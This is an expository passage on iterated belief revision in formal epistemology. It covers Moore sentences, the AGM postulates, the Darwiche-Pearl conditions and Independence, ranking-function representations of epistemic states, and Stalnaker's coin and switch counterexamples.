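| Lindström and Rabinowicz | Beliefs are about a specified situation | It believes that it did not believe h before |
| Bonanno | Belief operators carry a time | It believes at time 1 that it did not believe h at time 0 |
| van Benthem | Conditional belief and belief after an upgrade come apart | It believes that it now believes h |
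| Segerberg | Revising by h means revising by h ∧ Bh | It believes that it now believes h |

Enqvist and Olsson argue that Lindström and Rabinowicz, Bonanno and van Benthem all give the same answer, because each separates the situation before the revision from the situation after it. They support this by translating van Benthem's logic into the two-dimensional logic, and the two-dimensional logic into Bonanno's. They compare the agreement to the discovery that different definitions of a computable function pick out the same functions. The comparison is generous, because the translations guarantee only that valid inferences stay valid. Enqvist and Olsson leave open whether an inference must be valid if its translation is.

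Their objection to Segerberg is more convincing. He gives no independent reason why learning that it is raining should always involve learning that one believes it is raining. People often pick up beliefs without reflecting on them, and his definition doesn't cover those cases. The same critics also find it odd that in 1994 he and Rabinowicz used a two-dimensional logic for a closely related puzzle, Fitch's argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is known already. The Moore sentence is another reason to prefer the other three, because Alice's friend told her something true and it would be strange if her beliefs collapsed.

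Another advantage of van Benthem's version is that it determines the agent's beliefs about the new situation, whereas the two-dimensional logic determines only the agent's new beliefs about the old one. Lindström and Rabinowicz wanted to add "transfer principles", by which new factual beliefs about the old situation carry over to the new one, but they found it hard to say which beliefs about beliefs should carry over. The reduction axiom settles this by equating every belief about the new situation with an old belief conditional on the evidence, as long as the evidence is true in some world. For factual sentences, that conditional belief is also what the agent comes to believe about the old situation, so the transfer principle follows as a theorem.

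Lindström and Rabinowicz also describe a "forward-looking" revision, in which the agent must reach a state where it believes φ about that very state. Their example is a computer instructed to reorganise its beliefs to accommodate φ. This is close to the reading on which learning Bφ means coming to believe φ. Such a revision must satisfy Success, so some tasks are impossible. For example, an agent with accurate beliefs about itself cannot follow the instruction "believe that it is raining and that you don't believe it" without becoming inconsistent.

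### Which sentences can nobody believe?

Yamada asks exactly which sentences have this property. A sentence is unbelievable if no agent in any model of the relevant kind believes it, and unknowable if no agent believes it while it is true. In KD45, the following are equivalent:

- φ is unbelievable.
- φ is unknowable.
- φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬Bφ, "φ, and I do not believe φ".

If an agent can believe φ, it can also know φ, in the sense of believing φ when φ is true. Suppose the agent believes φ at w. Then φ is true at some world v accessible from w. The agent has the same beliefs at v as at w, so at v it believes φ and φ is true. A sentence φ is therefore unbelievable exactly when it is unknowable, which is when φ always implies ¬Bφ. Every unbelievable φ is thus equivalent to its own Moore sentence, φ ∧ ¬Bφ.

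In S5, the logic of knowledge in which every world also has an arrow to itself, the list gains two dynamic conditions. The first is that whenever φ is true, announcing it deletes at least one world. The second is that φ becomes false after finitely many repeated announcements. Holliday and Icard had already proved in 2010 that these two conditions are equivalent to each other and to φ being unbelievable.

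If nobody can believe φ, then wherever φ is true the agent considers possible some world where φ is false, and announcing φ deletes that world. For a single agent, only finitely many combinations of the facts that φ mentions can remain open, and each true announcement removes at least one, so repeated announcements must eventually make φ false. Conversely, if an agent can believe φ, then φ is true in every world of some model, and announcing it there changes nothing, however often one does it.

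A sentence about an agent's beliefs may have to be announced twice before it becomes false. Consider "Either it is raining and you don't believe it is, or the trains are late and you believe that it is raining but not that the trains are late". Suppose that it is raining, the trains are late, and Alice has no view on either. She learns from the first announcement that it is raining, and the sentence is still true because its second half now holds. She learns from the second announcement that the trains are late, and the sentence becomes false.

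Joining two Moore sentences with "or" can give a sentence that an agent can believe. Yamada's example is "p and I don't believe p, or q and I don't believe q". An agent can believe this by believing that at least one of p and q is true while being unsure of each. Yamada's test for such cases rewrites the sentence so that no belief operator stands inside another, then checks whether the facts the agent would have to believe conflict with anything the agent would have to leave open. Believing p conflicts with leaving ¬p open, but believing "p or q" doesn't conflict with leaving ¬p open or with leaving ¬q open. Success can still fail for this sentence. Suppose Alice leaves open "both", "only p" and "neither". The announcement removes "neither", so she then believes p and is unsure about q. She doesn't believe the sentence, because it is now false in the world where only p holds.

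Introspection makes Moore sentences unbelievable. Yamada proves that without it, in models where the only requirement is that every world has at least one arrow, only contradictions are unbelievable. If φ is true at some world, one can add a new world whose only arrow leads there, and the agent believes φ at the new world. For example, before seeing the hiring record, the biased employer believed both that candidates of one gender are better qualified and that they themselves didn't believe it, which is a Moore sentence.

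## Which reorderings satisfy the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl conditions?

Changing the agent's beliefs doesn't change the truth value of factual evidence, so such evidence can satisfy Success, while a Moore sentence cannot. Lexicographic, conservative and restrained revision all satisfy Success and the other seven AGM postulates for factual evidence. The AGM postulates constrain only part of the plausibility order, so we need conditions on the whole order to choose between the three.

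### From postulates to an order

Grove's spheres already connect the AGM postulates to a plausibility order, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved a version of this result for finite languages in 1991. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) restates it: a revision operation satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if we can assign each belief set a total order on worlds with two properties. The most plausible worlds are exactly those the belief set leaves open, and the beliefs after revising by φ are the sentences true in all the most plausible φ-worlds.

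One direction is easy, since taking the most plausible φ-worlds satisfies each postulate. The other direction requires constructing an order from the way an agent revises. For any two worlds w and v, a finite language has a sentence that is true in exactly those two. Suppose the agent revises by it, and let w ≤ v mean that w is compatible with the agent's new beliefs. By Success, only w and v can be compatible with those beliefs, and by Consistency at least one of them is, so any two worlds are comparable.

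The order must also be transitive, which follows from Superexpansion and Subexpansion. Suppose the agent revises by a sentence that is true in several worlds, and at least one of some pair of those worlds is still open. The postulates imply that revising by that pair alone would have left the same members of the pair open. Now suppose w ≤ v and v ≤ u, and the agent revises by the sentence true in just w, v and u. At least one of the three is still open. If u is open, so is v, because v ≤ u, and if v is open, so is w, because w ≤ v. So w is open in every case. It would therefore also be open after revising by the pair w and u alone, which means that w ≤ u.

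- If u remains open, so does v. Otherwise revising by the pair v and u would leave only u, contrary to v ≤ u.
- If v remains open, so does w, for the same reason.
- At least one of the three remains open, so w does. Looking at just w and u then gives w ≤ u.

Hans Rott found a single condition that can replace these two postulates, given the other six. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, revising by "φ or ψ" must give the result of revising by φ, the result of revising by ψ, or the beliefs common to both results. The three cases correspond to φ being more plausible than ψ, less plausible, or equally plausible.

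### How little AGM requires of the next order

The theorem determines which worlds come first after a revision, but not how the others are ordered. After Alice hears that her door is not locked, w2 (unlocked, lights off) must come first. The postulates allow any ordering, ties included, of w1 (locked, lights off), w3 (locked, lights on) and w4 (unlocked, lights on), which gives thirteen possibilities.

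A revision can satisfy all the AGM postulates and still be very crude. When the evidence contradicts the agent's beliefs, full meet revision keeps only the evidence and its consequences. Jin and Thielscher cite it in support of Rott's remark that it is "a pure myth" that belief revision theory rests on minimal change. An agent that revises this way orders worlds in only two levels, one for the worlds compatible with its beliefs and one for all the rest.

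The wording of the evidence can affect what an agent believes after a second revision, because extensionality requires p and ¬¬p to produce the same beliefs but not the same order of worlds. Booth and Meyer describe an agent that believes p after either message. If it then learns ¬p, it believes q if the first message was p, and ¬q if the first message was ¬¬p. They therefore add a postulate that requires equivalent messages to produce the same order. Deletion, the three reorderings and Camargo's numerical policies all satisfy it, because they depend only on which worlds make the evidence true.

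### The Darwiche-Pearl conditions

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions on successive revisions. Let S be an epistemic state, B(S) its belief set, and S ∗ φ ∗ ψ the state after revising by φ and then by ψ. Each condition on beliefs (DP) has a counterpart (CR) that compares the order of worlds before the agent learns φ (≤) with the order afterwards (≤′).

| | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the order |
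|---|---|---|
| 1 | DP1: If ψ implies φ, then B(S ∗ φ ∗ ψ) = B(S ∗ ψ) | CR1: If φ is true in w and v, then w ≤′ v if and only if w ≤ v |
| 2 | DP2: If ψ implies ¬φ, then B(S ∗ φ ∗ ψ) = B(S ∗ ψ) | CR2: If φ is false in w and v, then w ≤′ v if and only if w ≤ v |
| 3 | DP3: If φ ∈ B(S ∗ ψ), then φ ∈ B(S ∗ φ ∗ ψ) | CR3: If φ is true in w and false in v, then w < v implies w <′ v |
| 4 | DP4: If ¬φ ∉ B(S ∗ ψ), then ¬φ ∉ B(S ∗ φ ∗ ψ) | CR4: If φ is true in w and false in v, then w ≤ v implies w ≤′ v |

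In words, the four pairs come to this:

- DP1: later evidence that is more specific makes the earlier evidence redundant. CR1: the φ-worlds keep their order among themselves.
- DP2: later evidence that contradicts the earlier evidence cancels it. CR2: the other worlds keep their order among themselves.
- DP3: if the agent would believe φ on learning ψ, it still does so when it has learned φ first. CR3: a φ-world that was ahead of another world stays ahead.
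- DP4: if learning ψ would not make the agent reject φ, it still doesn't when the agent has learned φ first. CR4: a φ-world that was at least level with another world doesn't fall behind it.

Darwiche and Pearl proved that, for a revision that satisfies the AGM postulates, each condition on beliefs is equivalent to its counterpart on the order. The proof again uses sentences that are true in just two worlds. If φ is false in two worlds and ψ is true only in those two, DP2 requires the agent to choose between them as it would have before learning φ, so their order is unchanged. Conversely, if the worlds where φ is false keep their order, then any ψ that contradicts φ has the same most plausible worlds as before.

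For the third pair, first assume DP3. Let φ be true in w and false in v, with w < v, and let ψ be true only in these two worlds. Learning ψ alone would make the agent believe φ. By DP3, the agent also believes φ after learning φ and then ψ, so w <′ v. Conversely, assume CR3 and suppose the agent would believe φ on learning ψ. Then some ψ-world where φ is true is strictly more plausible than every ψ-world where φ is false. By CR3 it remains so after the agent learns φ, so the most plausible ψ-worlds are still all φ-worlds, and the agent who then learns ψ believes φ.

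None of the four conditions follows from the others. *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, a computer-checked treatment of Darwiche and Pearl's paper, contains four small models where a revision satisfies Success and three of the conditions but violates the remaining one. The worlds are a, b, c and d, with their ranks listed in that order.

| Condition broken | Evidence is true in | Old ranks | New ranks | What goes wrong |
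|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR1 | b, c, d | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | d overtakes c |
| CR2 | c, d | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | b overtakes a |
| CR3 | a, b | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 2, 3 | b loses its lead over c |
| CR4 | a, b | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1, 3 | b falls behind c |

The conditions make sense only if revision operates on epistemic states. Darwiche and Pearl first stated them for belief sets, and Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann pointed out that DP2 then contradicts the AGM postulates. For example, Alice believes that her door is locked and the lights are off, while a colleague believes that the door is locked and the lights are on. Both learn that the door is unlocked and the lights are off, so they now have the same belief set. Then both learn that the door is locked after all. DP2 requires each to believe what they would have believed had they learned only this, so Alice must believe that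 the lights are off and her colleague that they are on. A function that takes only their belief set and the new information as input cannot give both results. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids the contradiction by revising epistemic states, which can differ between agents with the same beliefs.

For Alice, the conditions allow four of the thirteen possible orders. CR2 keeps w1 ahead of w3, and CR4 prevents w4 from falling behind w3, with which it was tied. World w4 can therefore be ahead of w1, level with w1, between w1 and w3, or level with w3.

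### The red bird and the Independence condition

Darwiche and Pearl argue against conservative revision with the example of a red bird. An agent believes that an animal it sees is a red bird, and an expert then says that it isn't a bird. Under conservative revision, the agent loses its belief that the animal is red, although nobody has given it a reason to doubt the colour. Yet conservative revision satisfies all four Darwiche-Pearl conditions. DP1 and DP2 don't apply because "not a bird" implies neither that the animal is red nor that it isn't. DP3 doesn't apply because learning only "not a bird" would not have made the agent believe "red". DP4 does apply, but it only prevents the agent from concluding that the animal is not red.

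Conservative revision follows a stronger rule, which Craig Boutilier introduced: if learning φ leads the agent to reject ψ, then learning φ and then ψ has the same result as learning ψ alone. A message that contradicts the agent's beliefs therefore cancels the effect of the message before it. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) calls this kind of revision "contingent", because the agent trusts the new information only in the situations it currently finds most believable. For example, the agent accepted "red" only on the assumption that it was looking at a bird.

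Jin and Thielscher describe the fault as an implicit dependence. One belief depends on another if the agent would lose the first on learning that the second is false. The animal's colour and species were unrelated, but after a conservative revision the belief "red" depends on the belief "bird". To avoid this, the agent has to gain the conditional belief that the animal is red even if it isn't a bird. The Darwiche-Pearl conditions protect certain conditional beliefs that the agent already has, and DP4 prevents it from gaining certain unwelcome ones, but none of them requires it to gain any.

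Their remedy, which Booth and Meyer proposed independently, is the Independence condition:

- On beliefs: if ¬φ ∉ B(S ∗ ψ), then φ ∈ B(S ∗ φ ∗ ψ). If learning ψ alone would not make the agent reject φ, then the agent believes φ after learning φ and then ψ.
- On the order: if φ is true in w and false in v, then w ≤ v implies w <′ v. A φ-world that was at least level with another world ends up strictly ahead of it.

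The proof that the two versions match is similar to the one for DP3. If w and v are the only ψ-worlds and w ≤ v, then the agent does not believe ¬φ after learning ψ alone. The agent must therefore believe φ after learning φ and then ψ, which requires w <′ v. Conversely, if the agent does not believe ¬φ after learning ψ alone, then φ is true in at least one of the most plausible ψ-worlds. Learning φ makes this world strictly more plausible than every ψ-world where φ is false, so the agent believes φ after then learning ψ.

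Independence combines the "if" part of DP4 with the "then" part of DP3, and it implies both conditions. It gives the right answer about the animal because learning only "not a bird" would not have ruled out "red". Booth and Meyer call a revision admissible if it satisfies Independence, DP1, DP2 and the AGM postulates in the stronger form that makes equivalent messages produce the same order.

### Alice's second message

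The four orders that the Darwiche-Pearl conditions allow Alice all come from rules already defined, but each leads to different beliefs when another message arrives. Suppose she has learned that the door is unlocked (¬p) and then learns either that the lights are on (¬q), or that the door is locked if and only if the lights are off (p ↔ q), meaning that she either locked the door and turned off the lights or forgot to do both.

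| Rule | Order after ¬p | Door, after ¬q | Door, after p ↔ q instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | w2, w1, then w3 and w4 tied | no view | locked |
| Restrained | w2, w1, w4, w3 | unlocked | locked |
| \*5 | w2, then w1 and w4 tied, then w3 | unlocked | no view |
| Lexicographic | w2, w4, w1, w3 | unlocked | unlocked |

Independence rules out only the conservative order. If the message ¬q had come first, it would have left open whether the door is unlocked, so the agent should keep believing the earlier message that it is. The red bird example has the same structure, with colour in place of the door and species in place of the lights.

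The message p ↔ q is a harder case. If it had come first, Alice would still have believed that she did both things, so she would have rejected "the door is unlocked". Independence therefore requires nothing here, and the rules differ on which message she should give up.

Booth and Meyer identify the extra condition behind each choice. The messages ¬p and p ↔ q are logically compatible, but each, taken alone, would lead Alice to reject the other. Booth and Meyer call such messages counteracting. Restrained revision is the only admissible revision in which Alice always gives up the earlier of two counteracting messages. Lexicographic revision satisfies Recalcitrance, which means that Alice keeps believing the earlier message after any later one that is logically compatible with it. It is the only rule that satisfies AGM, DP1, DP2 and Recalcitrance, just as conservative revision is the only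 one that satisfies AGM and Boutilier's condition.

Among the revisions that satisfy the Darwiche-Pearl conditions, conservative revision changes the order least and lexicographic revision changes it most. Restrained revision changes it least among the admissible revisions.

### The operations compared

The table uses the version of Independence that concerns the order. For deletion and \*2, worlds without a rank count as less plausible than every ranked world and as tied with each other.

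| Operation | Success | CR1 | CR2 | CR3 | CR4 | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and \*2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexicographic and \*0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conservative | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Restrained | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| \*1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| \*3 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| \*4 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
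| \*5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The reasons are as follows, with φ as the evidence:

- Deletion and \*2 keep the order among φ-worlds and leave them ahead of the rest. CR2 fails because w1 was ahead of w3, and after the message ¬p neither has a rank. If Alice then hears that the door is locked, no ranked world fits the message, so the revision cannot give her consistent beliefs.
- Lexicographic revision and \*0 keep the old order inside both groups, which gives CR1 and CR2. They put every φ-world strictly ahead of every other world, which gives the remaining four.
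- Conservative revision moves only the best φ-worlds, which were already ahead of all other φ-worlds, so CR1 holds. It never changes the order among worlds where φ is false, so CR2 holds. A φ-world either goes to the front or keeps its place relative to worlds where φ is false, so CR3 and CR4 hold. Independence fails because w3 and w4 remain tied after ¬p.
- Restrained revision satisfies CR1 to CR4 for the same reasons. It also breaks each tie between a φ-world and another world in favour of the φ-world, so it satisfies Independence.
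- Policy \*1 raises every world where φ is false by 1. Distances inside each group stay the same and the φ-worlds gain on the others, so all the conditions on the order hold. Success fails because a gain of 1 may not be enough to put a φ-world first.
- Policy \*3 raises worlds where φ is false from rank 0 to rank 1 and changes nothing else. If Alice hears that the lights are on, w1 becomes tied with w2, so CR2 fails. CR1, CR3 and CR4 hold because φ-worlds keep their provisional ranks and no other world's rank falls. Independence fails because w3 and w4 remain tied after ¬p. Success fails because Alice is left with no view about the door.
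- Policy \*4 puts all φ-worlds strictly ahead in their old order, so everything except CR2 holds. CR2 fails because it ties all the other worlds, including w1 and w3. This is why Alice lost her belief about the lights when a second message reversed the first.
- Policy \*5 shifts each group as a block, so CR1 and CR2 hold. The best φ-worlds get rank 0 and the best of the others get rank 1, so Success holds. The other three conditions fail if the agent already believes the evidence firmly.

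A model with three worlds shows the failure of \*5. Suppose "p and q" has rank 0, "p and not q" has rank 2, and "not p and q" has rank 3. The agent receives evidence for p, which it already believes. The p-worlds keep ranks 0 and 2, and the remaining world falls from 3 to 1. That world is now more plausible than "p and not q", so CR3 and CR4 fail, and Independence fails with them. If the agent then learns that exactly one of p and q is true, it believes ¬p, although it would have believed p without the earlier evidence for p.

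Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States for Iterated Belief Revision*, note that Spohn's rule, of which \*5 is an instance, meets the Darwiche-Pearl conditions if the evidence starts with a rank above 0, that is, if the agent disbelieved it. Otherwise, the rule may weaken a belief or only reorder the worlds. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) likewise prove DP1 and DP2 for Spohn's rule in general, but DP3 and DP4 only for a canonical version of it.

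Jin and Thielscher repair the rule with "reinforcement revision". Like \*5, it shifts the φ-worlds down until the best has rank 0, but it then raises every other world by a fixed positive amount m instead of placing the best of them at a set rank. In the three-world model with m = 1, the ranks become 0, 2 and 4, so evidence for p strengthens the belief in p. Jin and Thielscher prove that their rule satisfies the AGM postulates, DP1, DP2 and Independence, even if m varies from one message to the next.

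Policy \*1 satisfies all the conditions on the order, yet Alice needs two weak messages to conclude that her door is unlocked, so the conditions don't guarantee that the agent believes the evidence. Schwind and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of epistemic spaces, treat the same shift as an example of an "improvement" operator, which must make the evidence more plausible but need not make the agent believe it. On that classification, Camargo is right that \*1 fails as an AGM revision, but it is still a respectable rule for gradual change.

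### Do the conditions capture ranking theory?

Spohn's rule inspired Darwiche and Pearl's conditions, but Aravanis (2025), in *Darwiche and Pearl's Iterated Belief Revision*, proves that the conditions do not give a number-free description of it, even with Independence added. He says that a ranking function imitates a revision operation at an epistemic state if, for every finite sequence of messages, some choice of positive firmness values makes Spohn's rule produce the same beliefs. An operation is Spohn-expressible if some ranking function imitates it at every state. He restricts the analysis to evidence that contradicts the agent's beliefs, which avoids the trouble with \*5.

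Every Spohn-expressible operation satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl conditions and Independence, because Spohn's rule moves the φ-worlds down as a block and the others up as a block. Conservative revision violates Independence, so it is not Spohn-expressible. For example, when Alice learns that her door is unlocked, conservative revision keeps w3 and w4 tied, but no firmness value in Spohn's rule does.

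The converse fails, and Aravanis's counterexample needs only five worlds. At the start, a is the most plausible, b and c are tied behind it, then comes d, and then e. Consider how the agent responds to two alternative messages:

- After "neither a nor b", the order is c, d, a, b, e.
- After "neither a nor c", the order is b, a, d, e, c.

Both changes satisfy CR1, CR2 and Independence, but no ranking function can produce both of them under Spohn's rule. That rule never changes the distance between two worlds if the evidence is true in both or false in both. The message "neither a nor b" is false in a and b and true in d and e, so the distance from a to b and the distance from d to e stay the same. Afterwards a and b both lie between d and e, so the distance from a to b must be smaller than the distance from d to e. By the same reasoning, the message "neither a nor c" puts d and e between a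 and c, so the distance from d to e must be smaller than the distance from a to c. But b and c started with the same rank, so they must be equally far from a.

The counterexample works because the conditions apply to each message separately and compare worlds only by which is ahead. The agent can therefore treat the gap between d and e as wide when one message arrives and narrow when another does. Aravanis proposes two further conditions that forbid this. They define when one pair of worlds is closer together than another, using the orders that result from messages that don't separate either pair. They then require that no other sequence of messages reverse the comparison. He proves that every Spohn-expressible operation meets both conditions, which leaves open whether every admissible revision that meets them is Spohn-expressible.

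How much this matters depends on whether the agent's degrees of disbelief mean anything. If they measure evidence, as in Huber's proposal to count independent sources, an agent who revises like Aravanis's treats the same evidence inconsistently. He gives medical diagnosis and fault detection as cases where uniform shifts matter. If the agent has only an ordering of worlds, there are no distances between them to keep uniform.

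*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (2019), by Aravanis, Pavlos Peppas and Mary-Anne Williams, shows that each of the four Darwiche-Pearl conditions conflicts with an axiom of Rohit Parikh's, which is meant to keep a revision from disturbing beliefs irrelevant to the evidence. Aravanis draws the unwelcome conclusion that Spohn-expressible operations also conflict with the axiom, since they satisfy the four conditions.

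### What should an epistemic state contain?

The representation theorem assigns every epistemic state a total order. This order determines what the agent believes after the next message, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it also determines the next order, so the state may be more than the order. Schwind and colleagues warned against equating the two in 2022. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) takes a total order to characterise the state.

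Suppose Alice's four worlds have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 2 in one case and 0, 5, 9 and 9 in another, so their order is the same in both. In each case she uses reinforcement revision with m = 1, learning first that the door is unlocked and then that it is locked if and only if the lights are off.

| | Ranks of w1 to w4 at first | After ¬p | Door, after p ↔ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly held beliefs | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 3, 1 | no view |
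| Firmly held beliefs | 0, 5, 9, 9 | 1, 0, 10, 4 | locked |

The two agents have the same order and apply the same rule to the same evidence, but they end up with different beliefs. Since reinforcement revision satisfies all the conditions, an order alone cannot represent every epistemic state that Darwiche and Pearl's framework allows.

Ranking functions do much better. Schwind and colleagues treat an epistemic state as a black box that takes in a sequence of messages and returns a set of beliefs. Two states are strongly equivalent if every sequence of messages leads to the same beliefs in both. In general, there can be more non-equivalent states than ranking functions, so ranking functions cannot represent them all. But if every state can be reached from one initial, empty state through finitely many revisions, ranking functions can represent any operation that satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl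 conditions. This assumption seems mild for an agent whose opinions all come from evidence, though it excludes agents who start with different prior opinions and have no common history.

This result is consistent with Aravanis's because the two answer different questions. Aravanis requires ranks to change by Spohn's rule, while Schwind and colleagues use ranking functions to represent the states and allow any rule for moving between them. For example, Spohn's rule cannot reproduce conservative revision, but one can carry it out on ranking functions by giving the best φ-worlds rank 0 and adding 1 to the rank of every other world. The 2026 paper proves that this operation is equivalent to conservative revision on plain orders.

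The numbers are redundant in that version, because two ranking functions with the same order always lead to the same beliefs. The 2026 paper therefore looks for a canonical space for each operation, with exactly one state for each distinct pattern of responses to evidence. The total orders form such a space for conservative and lexicographic revision. The ranking functions form one for \*1, because any two different ranking functions eventually lead to different beliefs under some sequence of messages, so an agent who revises by \*1 has to keep track of the numbers as well as the order.

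## Should an agent always obey the Darwiche-Pearl conditions?

The Darwiche-Pearl conditions compare worlds only by whether the evidence φ is true in them. But evidence usually comes from a source, and a message can tell the agent something about its source. In *Iterated belief revision* (2009), Robert Stalnaker argues that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without a way to represent such "meta-information". He offers counterexamples to DP1, which covers later evidence that is more specific than the earlier evidence, and DP2, which covers later evidence that contradicts it.

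### Two coins and five observers

Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, examine the counterexample to DP2. Someone flips two fair coins and puts each in its own box. Reports then arrive in three stages:

1. Two independent, reliable observers report that coin 1 and coin 2 are both heads up.
2. Carla reports that coin 1 is tails up, and Dora reports that coin 2 is tails up. They are also independent, and more reliable than the first pair.
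3. Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that coin 1 is heads up.

Elmer said nothing about coin 2, so the agent should believe that coin 1 is heads and coin 2 is tails. But DP2 requires the agent to end up with the beliefs it would have had without stage 2, because Elmer's report contradicts the evidence from that stage, "both are tails". Without that evidence, the agent would have believed that both coins were heads, and Elmer's report would have fitted that belief. The agent must therefore believe that coin 2 is heads, although the only observer to say so was less reliable than Dora.

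Every rule that satisfies DP2 and the AGM postulates gives this result. According to Stalnaker, DP2 makes the agent take back "the totality of any information that is overturned", so the agent loses more when the message is longer. If Alice accepts a list of a thousand claims as one piece of evidence and then learns that the first is false, DP2 makes her discard what she learned from the list about the other 999.

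However, the argument treats Carla's and Dora's reports as a single piece of evidence. If the five reports arrive one at a time, lexicographic upgrade, which satisfies DP2, gives the right answer. Its final order, from most to least plausible, is HT, HH, TT, TH (where HT means coin 1 landed heads and coin 2 tails), whoever speaks first in each pair. Stalnaker observes that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a single input. So the example refutes DP2 only for some ways of dividing up the evidence, but an agent that obeys DP2 needs a principle for dividing it, which the Darwiche-Pearl conditions don't provide.

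### Three switches

The counterexample to DP1 uses a structure from Matthew Ginsberg's 1986 discussion of counterfactuals. In a version with three switches, independent observers report that switch 1 is up, switch 2 is down and switch 3 is up. The agent then learns that all three switches are in the same position. Either observer 2 is wrong and all are up, or observers 1 and 3 are wrong and all are down. A cautious agent leaves both possibilities open.

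Suppose instead that the agent first learns only that switches 1 and 2 match. It now doubts observer 1 or observer 2, but it still believes that switch 3 is up. When it then learns that all three match, it concludes that all are up. Since "all three match" implies "1 and 2 match", DP1 requires the same beliefs in both cases, and the cautious agent violates it.

This agent violates the AGM postulate Subexpansion as well as DP1. Suppose an agent revises by φ and then by φ ∧ ψ, where ψ is compatible with its beliefs after φ. By Inclusion and Vacuity, the result is the same as simply adding ψ to those beliefs. By DP1, it is also the same as revising by φ ∧ ψ alone. Together these give Subexpansion. Stalnaker therefore holds that we should either accept both DP1 and Subexpansion or reject both.

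The example works only if some worlds are incomparable. Suppose that an error by observer 1, 2 or 3 raises a world's rank by r₁, r₂ or r₃ respectively, and that the increases from independent errors add up. "All up" then has rank r₂, "all down" has rank r₁ + r₃, and the world where only observer 1 is wrong has rank r₁. To be undecided in both cases, the agent needs r₂ = r₁ and r₂ = r₁ + r₃, so r₃ must be 0, which means the agent never trusted observer 3. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that plausibility orders are total, and a weaker reason to doubt DP1 for an agent whose order is total.

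### Putting the sources into the worlds

The main reply to the coin example is that its four worlds leave out too much. If a world also specifies who says what, the evidence becomes "Carla says that coin 1 is tails". Pacuit and colleagues build such a model, in which two coins and six possible reports give 256 worlds instead of four. A false report at stage t is γᵗ times as likely as a true one, where γ is a small positive number, so later observers are more reliable.

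The powers of γ behave like ranks. Each false report adds 1 to the rank at the first stage, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. The table gives the rank of each position of the coins after normalising.

| Coins | After the first pair | After Carla and Dora | After Elmer | After Elmer, if errors in a pair are linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TH | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
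| TT | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the reports are independent, the agent ends up believing HT, which is the intuitive result. The last column comes from a second model, in which one false report in a pair makes the other less reliable, as might happen if Carla and Dora had used the same faulty scanner. Elmer's correction of Carla then also undermines Dora's report, and the agent believes HH, as DP2 requires. The agent also believes HH in a third model, where Carla and Dora use the same method and Elmer almost always defers to Carla. He overrules her only if he suspects the method, which he does only when both reports are false. His disagreement with Carla is therefore evidence against Dora's report.

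Pacuit and colleagues make γ infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number, and prove that the resulting revisions satisfy the AGM postulates. They conclude that Stalnaker's story was too incomplete to be a good counterexample. That is a little harsh, since Stalnaker says that the sources are independent and that if he learned one report was wrong, he would still believe the other, which fits the first model. But both he and Pacuit and colleagues accept that the positions of the coins alone don't determine the answer.

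In the larger model, DP2 no longer applies to the example because the later evidence doesn't contradict the earlier evidence: "Carla and Dora say tails" and "Elmer says heads" can both be true. Friedman and Halpern make the point more generally in *Belief Revision*, arguing that nobody can judge a postulate without first saying what an observation is and how firmly the agent believes it.

In one account, the agent knows that its observations are true. It starts with a ranking of possible histories, and each observation rules out the histories that conflict with it. Observing φ and then ψ has the same effect as observing φ ∧ ψ. This account satisfies the AGM postulates and the Darwiche-Pearl conditions, but DP2 holds vacuously, because the agent can never observe φ and later something that contradicts φ. An unreliable sensor fits the account if the agent observes the sensor's reading and infers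 the state of the world from it.

### When a message says only that φ is true

Saving DP2 in this way does not settle how the reports change the agent's beliefs about the coins or Alice's door, but we can calculate this. Let π(w) be the rank of a factual world w, and let l(w) be the rank of receiving the message "φ" in that world, where a higher rank means a more surprising message. After the message, w has rank π(w) + l(w), and we then normalise the ranks.

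- If l is 0 wherever φ is true and z wherever it is false, this is Shenoy's rule with weight z. All four conditions on the order hold.
- If l differs between two worlds where φ is true, the message can change their order, so CR1 can fail.
- If l differs between two worlds where φ is false, CR2 can fail in the same way.

The coin example is a case of the last kind. The message "both are tails" contains one error if the coins are HT and two if they are HH, so it is more surprising in HH. But CR2 requires HH to stay more plausible than HT.

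CR1 fails just as easily. Suppose the caretaker in Alice's building notices an unlocked door only if the room is lit. His message that her door is unlocked then favours w4 (unlocked, lights on) over w2 (unlocked, lights off), and she should probably conclude that she left the lights on. But CR1 requires her to keep ranking w2 as more plausible than w4. As in Friedman and Halpern's example of the trekker who sees the weather in Boston, receiving the message gives the agent information beyond its content. The Darwiche-Pearl conditions suit messages that give no such extra information. Peter Grünwald and Halpern studied a probabilistic version of this requirement, called "coarsening at random", and Pacuit and colleagues suggest using it to separate misapplications of the theory from genuine counterexamples. An example is a misapplication if a more detailed set of worlds removes the problem,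 and a genuine counterexample if every such repair is impossible or contrived.

Success also assumes that the message outweighs the agent's earlier beliefs. In Friedman and Halpern's second account, a new observation is weighed against those beliefs. Their example is a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land at the same time. She will probably not give up her theory after one experiment, though she might after several.

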